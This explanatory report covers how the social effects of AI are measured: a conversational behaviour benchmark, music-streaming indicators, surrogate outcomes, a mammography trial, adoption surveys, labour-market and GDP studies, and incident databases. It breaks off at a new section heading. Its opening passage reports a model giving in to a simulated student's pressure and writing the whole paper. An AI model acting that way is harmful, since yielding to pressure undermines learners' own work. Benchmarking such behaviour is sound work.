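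Some failures appeared only after several turns. A simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the thesis and outline of a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire paper. It later refused to invent citations. A single-question test would probably have recorded the request for ideas or the refusal, but not the paper writing.

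The benchmark measures models' behaviour, not its consequences, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge. Whether the student learns less depends on what they would have done otherwise and whether they study the essay afterwards. The failure rates also don't apply to ordinary use. Experts who reviewed 86 of the conversations judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of them.

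The models did worst on learning, where they showed desirable behaviour in 46% of conversations and avoided harmful behaviour in only 16%. Experts also disagreed most in this area. Several outside experts rated the same conversations on four of the metrics, and pairs of them agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, least often on whether a model had guided a learner step by step. The AI judge matched the experts' majority verdict in 83% of cases, so disagreement about what counts as good teaching may be a bigger problem than the judge's mistakes.

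A few metrics may be too strict. All ten models failed every one of the 420 conversations that tested whether they avoided intruding on a user's planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to recheck the scoring before attributing the failures to the models.

A randomised trial could show whether the scores predict effects on people. Researchers could give some students a model that scores high on the learning metrics and others a model that scores low, then test all of them without AI a few months later. If students with the higher-scoring model learned no more than the others, the metrics would be poor indicators of learning.

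### From an outcome to an indicator

Measuring a social effect requires naming the outcome, picking an observable proxy for it, and choosing a baseline and a denominator. The music streaming service Deezer has published figures on AI-generated songs that vary widely with the denominator. In October, the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In November, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) added that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists.

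| Outcome of interest | Indicator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on the service | AI share of uploads | Over 50% on peak days |
| What people and bots play | AI share of streams | 1–3% |
| What people play | AI share of streams after removing fraud | About 0.15–0.45% |
| Any exposure to AI music | New subscribers with at least one AI track | 57% |

The range of 0.15–0.45% assumes that 85% of AI streams are still fraudulent. It is the most relevant of the four for musicians' income, because Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments. To estimate lost income, a researcher would also need to know what listeners would have played if there had been no AI music.

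The 57% figure is compatible with very little AI music. If a typical collection has 500 tracks and 0.17% of all tracks in collections are AI-generated, 57% of people will have at least one (1 − 0.9983⁵⁰⁰). The indicator is also very sensitive to detection errors. A detector that wrongly flagged one human-made track in a thousand would flag at least one track in 39% of such collections, even if none contained AI music. The same error rate would hardly change the measured share of uploads that are AI-generated.

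In April, Deezer received about 75,000 AI tracks a day, or 44% of uploads, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Using this as the baseline for a rise to "more than 50%" would compare an ordinary day with a peak day. The April figures imply about 95,000 other tracks a day. If that number stayed the same, 90,000 AI tracks would have been about 49% of uploads on an ordinary day in October.

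Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so AI music might have a higher share of streams on a service that doesn't. The low share therefore doesn't measure how much AI music people would play if services treated it like any other music.

Whoever chooses the indicator also influences the conclusion. Deezer sells its detection software and presents itself as the leader in labelling AI music, so it benefits when AI music looks common and hidden. A musicians' union studying the same service would probably start with royalties. Deezer's November announcement contrasted the 57% with a survey in which 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But the survey covered streaming users in eight countries, while the 57% covers people who had just switched to Deezer. A fair comparison would ask the new subscribers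 whether they had such music in their playlists and then check.

### Predicting effects that take years

Many social outcomes take so long to appear that a decision can't wait for them. Mishra and colleagues record that at the 2019 AI Index workshop, Susan Athey gave the example of an education programme meant to raise earnings ten years later. She recommended looking for short-term measures, called surrogates, that predict the long-term outcome.

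Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates. Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that records who received the treatment and how the surrogates changed. The other consists of records of different people, with both the surrogates and the long-term outcome. In the simplest case, with two surrogates, the calculation is:

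predicted long-term effect = b₁ × (effect on surrogate 1) + b₂ × (effect on surrogate 2)

We estimate b₁ and b₂, the weights that best predict the outcome from the surrogates, from the records. Suppose an AI tutor raises pupils' mathematics scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 1. In older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.8 percentage points higher. The tutor should then raise the graduation rate by 2.8 percentage points (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.8).

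The prediction depends on three assumptions:

1. Unconfoundedness: the pupils with and without the tutor were otherwise comparable. Random assignment takes care of this.
2. Surrogacy: the tutor affects graduation only through the two scores.
3. Comparability: the scores predict graduation equally well in the records and among the pupils in the experiment.

Surrogacy would fail if the tutor's constant help also made pupils less persistent. If this lowered the graduation rate by 3 points, the true net effect would be a fall of 0.2 points, but the method would still predict a rise of 2.8. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work* (2026) warns that effects which bypass the surrogate are common in practice. Researchers can't test for them with these two datasets, because neither records both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

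Test-score gains may be especially hard to compare when some pupils use AI tutors. Records that follow pupils for ten years begin before those pupils had AI tutors. A pupil who gained a point with constant help may have learned something different from one who gained it by practising alone, so that point may be a weaker predictor of later outcomes.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme whose effects researchers had followed for nine years. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside and predicted them using records from three other sites. Six quarters of data on jobs, earnings and welfare payments were enough to come close to the real long-term effect. The standard error of the employment estimate was 35% smaller than that of a direct measurement. They see this as one entry in a future "library" of tested surrogates. The test supports using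 early employment to predict the results of similar training programmes, but nobody has an equivalent record for AI tutors or chatbots.

Online platforms have more experience with short experiments than anyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities, who agreed that short-term and long-term effects are usually in the same direction. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

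The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

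These cases are a reason for caution about judging a chatbot by how much people use it in the first week. Social effects are harder to measure than these cases suggest, because the long-term outcome here was still use of the platform, which companies record automatically. Even if early use perfectly predicted later use, it wouldn't show whether users were better off.

Sigerson and colleagues report that specialists generally prefer surrogates tested in long experiments to those learned from ordinary records. In such records, people with a lot of free time may use a service heavily both now and later, without the early use causing the later use. In medicine, *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) similarly extends methods that check across many trials whether effects on a surrogate predict effects on the real outcome.

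### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening is a good test of surrogates because it has a clear purpose, which is to prevent deaths. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, AI assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

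| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, as a share of all cancers found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Deaths from breast cancer | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Cancers that doctors find between screenings, called interval cancers, are a better surrogate for deaths than the number detected at screening. They tend to be aggressive and have a relatively poor prognosis, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, a report on another screening trial. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of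 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that condition. This is good evidence that AI doesn't make screening much worse, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI prevents interval cancers.

A trial large enough to detect a 12% reduction reliably would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as this trial had. That is why it is tempting to use the rise in sensitivity, which was statistically significant, as a surrogate.

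Sensitivity can rise without any benefit to patients. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. It was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% with AI and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0% without. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers.

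AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms and the women had treatment they didn't need. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to cause harm, so only longer follow-up can settle the question.

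Earlier trials showed that finding cancers early through mammography reduces deaths. Applying this result to AI screening requires the same assumptions as the surrogate index. Comparability means that each additional cancer AI finds must save as many lives as one found by the older method. Surrogacy means that AI must affect deaths only through detection. This assumption might fail because AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Hospitals could use the time saved to diagnose other patients sooner, or radiologists who read fewer images might gradually lose skill.

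The size of the reported effect also depends on which analysis is used. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial has produced three analyses of different populations and outcomes. In the first, which covered 80,033 women, 6.1 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, an increase of about 20% that narrowly missed statistical significance. In later figures, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of almost 30%.

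The trial is already a strong argument for AI in hospitals short of radiologists, because AI reduced the work of screening without increasing false alarms. A health ministry still needs data on deaths to claim that it saves lives.

### How weights decide a ranking

Countries, like screening programmes, do well on some measures and badly on others. A composite index combines the measures into one score, and the weights can decide who comes first. Suppose an index rates two countries on AI research and on public access to AI:

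| | Research | Access | Score with weights of 60/40 | Score with weights of 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 65 |
| Country B | 60 | 75 | 66 | 67.5 |

Country A leads whenever research counts for more than about 54% of the score. We can't determine from the data whether research should count for that much. That depends on what the index is for, and a research ministry and a consumer group could reasonably disagree.

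ImpactBench's scores show how weighting can change a ranking. Its main results count every conversation equally, so benchmarks with more metrics have more influence. Two of the 26 benchmarks supply 52% of the metrics on harmful behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also calculated the results with equal weight for each benchmark, which reduces their share to 8%. On avoiding harmful behaviour, GPT-5.6 Luna then fell from second to fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed first and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed last, so the ranking is informative about the extremes but much less so about models with similar scores.

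ImpactBench's public website presents such results on a label with letter grades. Under the heading "Overall Impact", Luna has a B- and Sonnet a C+, although their scores are close, at 0.71 and 0.69. Both models score 65.4% if all benchmarks have equal weight and desirable and harmful behaviour do too. The heading is also misleading, like the "hallucination rate", because it names an effect on people, while the grade summarises behaviour in simulated conversations.

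Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a well-known index of countries. Its 2024 version combined 42 indicators into a score for each of 36 countries and ranked the United States first, China second and the United Kingdom third. Users can change the weights to check whether a country's rank depends on the default ones, but they can't give weight to something the index doesn't measure. Many of its indicators measure inputs, such as research papers and private investment, so a country can rank highly even if AI has done little for its people.

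Such an index also inherits every problem of the counts it combines. Patent totals favour China and patent citations favour the United States, for example, so the choice of indicator matters even before the indicators are weighted. The choice of denominator can matter just as much. A country of 300 million people that publishes 15,000 AI papers a year produces 25 times as many as a country of 6 million that publishes 600, but only half as many per million people (50 versus 100).

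## Measuring adoption, jobs and growth

Estimates of how many businesses use AI also depend on which businesses are surveyed. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025. The United States Census Bureau, which surveys firms of every size, put the figure at 18% around the end of that year.

### Why adoption surveys disagree

The 88% comes from a survey in which the consultancy McKinsey asks respondents whether their organisation uses AI in at least one business function. The Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of employers whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, according to Dror Poleg, a writer who charts the results. A firm that uses AI only to prepare its annual report would count as a user in McKinsey's survey, but would count in the Census Bureau's only if it had done that work in the previous two weeks.

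The samples differ too. Most American firms are small, and the Census Bureau's headline figure gives every firm equal weight, whatever its size. The smallest size category in McKinsey's results is firms with revenue below $100 million, which would include nearly every firm in the United States.

Weighting firms by their number of workers can greatly change the measured adoption rate. Suppose 10 of 100 firms have 1,000 workers each and use AI, while the other 90 have 10 workers each and don't. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 92% of workers (10,000 of 10,900) work for a firm that does. The real difference is smaller. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore explains only 14 points of the 70-point gap with McKinsey's figure, and the rest must come from differences in wording,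 sample and respondents.

The results of two other surveys from about the same time fall in between. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one that asks individuals about their own use.

| Who is counted | What counts as adoption | Result |
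|---|---|---|
| Organisations of McKinsey's respondents, worldwide | AI in at least one business function | 88% |
| Businesses of senior managers in four countries | Any reported use of AI | 69% |
| Individuals in the United States | Own use of generative AI for work | 41% |
| US firms, weighted by employment | AI in a business function | 32% |
| US firms, each counted once | AI in a business function | 18% |

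The 32% is the share of workers whose firm uses AI somewhere, so it should be higher than the share who use AI themselves. Yet 41% of individuals say they use it for work. Some employees may use chatbots that their managers don't know about or don't count.

Estimates of adoption among the general public also disagree. Stanford HAI's report gives "53% population-level adoption" of generative AI as a headline figure and later ranks the United States 24th in the world with 28.3%. Both figures describe Americans, though a reader could easily take the first as a global figure and conclude that Americans lag far behind everyone else. The 53% comes from a survey of US residents aged 18 to 64, and the 28.3% comes from Microsoft's telemetry, which is data that software sends back to its maker.

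Changes in survey wording also make it hard to compare adoption over time. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" and began asking about use in any business function (Federal Reserve note, April 2026). Adoption was around 9% in mid-2025 under the old wording and 17–20% from December under the new one, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Adoption was growing quickly, but part of this doubling is due to the new question. TechInformed reports that adoption had reached just over 21% by the second quarter of 2026, close to what firms had predicted six months earlier.

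All these surveys count a firm with one occasional user the same as a firm that has rebuilt its work around AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found adoption "widespread but shallow" in a survey of American executives. Similarly, in nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation used agents at scale.

### Usage records

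AI companies can see what people do with their products. The Anthropic Economic Index uses Claude to match conversations with tasks in O*NET, a US government database that lists what people in each occupation do. A request to find an error in a program, for example, would match one of a software developer's tasks. Adding up the matches gives each occupation's share of use. Claude also classifies conversations by whether the user handed over the task, which Anthropic calls automation, or worked on it with the model, which it calls augmentation.

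Throughout 2025, close to 40% of use was for computer and mathematical tasks, while the share for education rose from 9% to about 14%. Automation rose from 41% of conversations in January to 49% in August and fell back to 45% in November. These numbers describe tasks rather than the people doing them, so a student who asks for help with a program adds to the share for software developers. The data also don't show whether anyone used the answer.

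The records also differ by product. About half of conversations with the Claude chatbot were augmentation, but 77% of the tasks that businesses ran through Anthropic's programming interface were automation, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Someone who looked only at chatbot records would miss the use most likely to replace labour.

One company's customers may not resemble another's. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI and Harvard, used automated classifiers to sort messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts. Only about 4% of the messages concerned programming, and more than 70% were unrelated to work. The two studies classify use differently, so the 4% and the 40% aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that neither company's records represent AI use as a whole. Neither study covers people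 who use no AI or who run open models on their own computers.

### Exposure is not displacement

Exposure scores rate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. The most common ones come from Eloundou and colleagues, who published *GPTs are GPTs* in 2024. They asked people and GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need additional software:

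exposure = (tasks exposed directly + 0.5 × tasks exposed with extra software) / all tasks

An occupation with 20 tasks, of which eight are exposed directly and six with extra software, has a score of 0.55.

A high score doesn't mean that jobs will disappear. Suppose AI halves the time a translator needs for each document, and prices fall. Translators' total hours rise by 25% if customers then order 2.5 times as many documents, but fall by 25% if they order only 1.5 times as many. The score is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure demand. It also doesn't measure whether employers will adopt the technology, or whether the tasks that remain are the ones that justify the job.

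### Young workers in exposed occupations

Researchers can combine exposure scores with employment records to see whether exposed occupations are losing jobs. The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its August 2026 version follows a fixed group of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure and compares employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

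Over that period, employment in these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the data show no widespread loss of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

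The gap has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, measured by a simple comparison that does not adjust for events at each firm. The study's headline figures make the increase look larger because earlier versions led with declines of 13% and then 16%, which came from a statistical model that does make that adjustment.

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them. These workers did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, so counts of layoffs would miss the change. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may also be slowing hiring across the whole American economy instead of raising unemployment.

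The comparison with older workers makes some rival explanations less likely. If demand for software had collapsed, experienced developers should have suffered too. Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, since job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, according to a study by Iscenko and Millet cited in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. But the employment gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes it.

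Education is harder to account for. Without adjustments, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference is 9 points. After further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 points lower to 3 points higher. These data can't show whether graduate jobs did poorly for a few years for reasons unrelated to AI, or whether AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

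Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where the Anthropic Economic Index shows people using AI mainly to automate tasks, and this relationship weakens steadily with age. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, whereas interest rates wouldn't obviously produce it. However, the evidence depends on records from one company's customers.

The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. It is reasonable to treat the gap as a real change in entry-level hiring at these firms, though its cause is still uncertain.

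### Other comparison groups

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a government household survey to study unemployment in the summer of 2026. They found no significant rise among recent graduates compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. When they also counted people who want a job but aren't looking for one, recent graduates' unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but they still found no significant increase that summer.

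This result is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a restaurant has a job, so the unemployment rate doesn't reflect the change. The household survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, which makes moderate effects hard to detect.

Another approach compares workers by whether their workplace has adopted AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, and found no significant effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. The study is good evidence against large early effects on people who already had jobs, but it predates today's agents.

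Each comparison group can rule out some explanations for a change in employment and leaves others open:

| Comparison group | Used by | Can rule out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in less exposed occupations | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | A weak job market for all young people | Other trouble in office and graduate jobs |
| Older workers in exposed occupations | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Falling demand for everyone in the occupation | A general hiring slowdown, which hurts newcomers most |
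| Older graduates | Fairlie and Wu | Falling demand for all graduates | A general hiring slowdown |
| Young people without a degree | Fairlie and Wu | A weak job market for all young people | Other trouble in graduate jobs |
| Workers whose employers don't encourage chatbots | Humlum and Vestergaard | Changes across a whole occupation | Other differences between the employers |

Comparing employers can also make AI look better for workers than it is, because if AI lets one firm take customers from another, employment may fall at the firm that doesn't use AI.

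Researchers in Norway can avoid unrepresentative samples because they have records for all private-sector employment. In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Hernaes and Kostøl (2026) found that between October 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and by 0.3% in the least exposed. The contrast with ADP's figures for young workers could reflect differences between the countries or peculiarities of ADP's sample.

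### Tracking the whole labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale University asks whether the American workforce is changing unusually fast. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that it uses a dissimilarity index, which in its standard form is:

D = ½ × sum over occupations of |share now − share at the start|

If programmers fall from 10% of workers to 7%, nurses rise from 10% to 13% and nothing else changes, the index is 3%, because 3% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

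The Budget Lab compared changes in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release with changes in earlier periods, including the spread of personal computers and the internet. In October 2025 it found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before generative AI was widespread. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

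This is strong evidence against a sudden upheaval across the economy, but the method can easily miss a large effect on a small group. In ADP's data, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of employees, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19% shortfall among them therefore equals about 1% of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19). Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, it would hardly show in a national total. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Dallas Fed similarly found, in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, that exposure was associated with falling employment only among younger workers, and they infer a slight effect on overall unemployment.

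### Data centres and GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what a country produces. Statisticians usually calculate it from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because imports are produced abroad. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $75 million of that goes on imported equipment, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $25 million.

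In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated how much data centre construction has added to American GDP. He first calculated how far spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the excess was 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of it went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP in domestic production (1.3 × 0.25). He then put the extra spending into the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which also accounts for knock-on effects such as higher interest rates.

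| Estimated effect by the third quarter of 2026 | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and the rise in share prices | +0.6% | −0.3 points |

Share prices affect growth because people spend more when their investments gain value. In the model, if the building boom and the stock market gains both ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year, well short of a recession.

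Furman presents this as the result of one model, which assumes that investment would have followed its old trend without AI. The true import share may also be higher than 75%, which would make the effect smaller. The estimate covers only spending on building AI and leaves out any productivity gains from using the data centres, so it would be the same if they turned out to be useless.

Rising prices also make investment harder to interpret. If spending on memory chips rises by 50% and their price rises by 25%, companies are buying only 20% more chips. The New York Fed (2026) reports that demand from AI has been pushing prices up for two years, and that the higher costs are reaching consumer electronics.

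### The value of free services

GDP counts what people pay, so a free chatbot adds little to it even if it saves someone a visit to an accountant. Brynjolfsson and other economists have tried to estimate what such tools are worth to their users, according to Stanford HAI. In online experiments with 1,400 people in 2025 and 2,000 in early 2026, they asked how much money users would accept to give up all generative AI for a month.

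| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US adults using generative AI | 95 million | 115 million |
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $125 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Total value per year | $112 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the number of users times the average monthly value times twelve. The average is 11 times the median, so a minority of people who value AI very highly account for most of the total. If everyone valued AI at the median, the total would be about $16 billion. Some of them may depend on these tools for their income, but a few careless answers could also change the estimate by billions of dollars.

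The $172 billion can't simply be added to GDP, because GDP values goods at their price, while this method values them at the compensation people would need to give them up. Tap water, for example, would be worth far more by this method than it is at its price.

### Why productivity statistics lag

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Trials of individual workers have often found that AI saves time on particular tasks, but the effect on a whole economy's productivity depends on the share of working hours those tasks take up. If they take up 5% of all working hours and AI cuts the time they need by 20%, it saves 1% of working time.

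Larger gains may require firms to reorganise. Rinehart (2026) gave the example of electricity in testimony to a Senate committee. Factories had been built around a large central engine that drove machines through belts, and manufacturers had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit of electric power.

Reorganising is an investment, but national accounts miss much of it because firms use their own staff's time to do it. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. In the first year of using AI, ten of them redesign the work instead of producing, and output falls to 90. The next year all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%, although the lasting improvement is 15%. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. It means that statistics can understate the benefit of a new technology at first and later overstate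 how quickly that benefit is arriving.

The J-curve makes recent American data hard to interpret. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a Stanford economist's view that the gains began to arrive in 2025. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas (2026) also concluded in March 2026 that AI was starting to show in the national figures, after a large upward revision. But in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on productivity to be small so far and attribute the recent pickup mainly to causes that predate generative AI. Furman sees a small increase but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

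The timing favours the more cautious view, since AI can't explain a rise that began before firms used it. AI could still have made a growing contribution since then. If AI is responsible, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that adopted it earliest and use it most. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives expect the largest gains in finance and highly skilled services, but that measured gains are smaller than the gains executives perceive. Output in these industries is especially hard to measure because legal advice and financial planning have no obvious unit to count.

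## Measuring harm

Statistics on jobs and output draw on records that firms have to keep, but few such records exist for the harm AI does. Most figures on harm therefore come from databases of incidents that somebody noticed and made public. The two best-known databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive launched in 2020, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

### What counts as an incident

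Anyone can send the AIID a news article, court filing or other document, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important role. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A chatbot's false answer usually doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it. A near miss counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot's dangerous movements count if a worker stops them by cutting the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

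Each incident gets one number, and editors attach later articles, lawsuits and recalls to it instead of opening new records. The harm has to be more than an ordinary inconvenience, but every incident above that threshold counts the same. For example, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, which counted as one incident, while two scams in which fraudsters sent owners AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs counted as two.

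The OECD's monitor is automated, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident has caused harm, for example to health, property, critical infrastructure or legal rights. A hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. The models also label each event's severity and check for duplicates by comparing the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor.

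The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. For example, the monitor lists Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors as an incident of 2 December 2026, although Anthropic agreed to it in 2025. The AIID's editors would have added the new article to the existing record.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
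|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| What it counts | Alleged harms and near misses | Harms and plausible future harms |
| Latest total | Numbers up to 1618 (end of July 2026) | About 19,565 (3 December 2026) |
| Recent pace | 148 new records from May to July 2026 | About 33 a day since mid-September |

The OECD's total is larger partly because it includes hazards. Nine of the 17 newest events on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on 3 December were hazards. Seven of those were warnings from public figures or authorities, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction. The total therefore includes speeches and interviews, so it isn't a count of harms.

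### Why counts are not rates

The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose reports double while use triples. The rate of reported harm then falls by a third. But if the chance that a harm gets reported has also halved, the true rate has risen by a third:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million |
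| Reported harms | 100 | 200 |
| Reported harms per million uses | 100 | 67 |
| Share of harms reported | 20% | 10% |
| Actual harms per million uses | 500 | 667 |

The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and Stanford HAI notes that both databases show a sharp increase. Yet the OECD reports that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether AI has become more or less dangerous to use. News coverage is a poor measure of how much people use AI, because a stock market boom can produce thousands of stories about AI without anyone using it more.

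The share of harms that reach a database also changes, sometimes because of one person's searches. After reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched local coverage for earlier cases (*AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton, 2026). As a result, 14 of the 25 records of political manipulation added from May to July concern Kosovo. The AIID added 36% more records in those months than in the previous three, or 22% more excluding the Kosovo cases. Atherton had also run similar searches of Balkan media for the earlier batch, so it isn't a clean baseline.

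New records also often describe old events. Of the first 122 records in the May–July batch, only about a third describe something that happened in those months. One is about a wrongful arrest in 2021.

Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and to miss harm inside private organisations. They advise against using incident counts to compare companies' safety without a measure of how much people use each company's products. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

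Incident databases are much better evidence of what can go wrong. One well-documented case is enough to show hospitals and banks that a certain failure is possible, and they can then check their own systems for it.

### Duties to report

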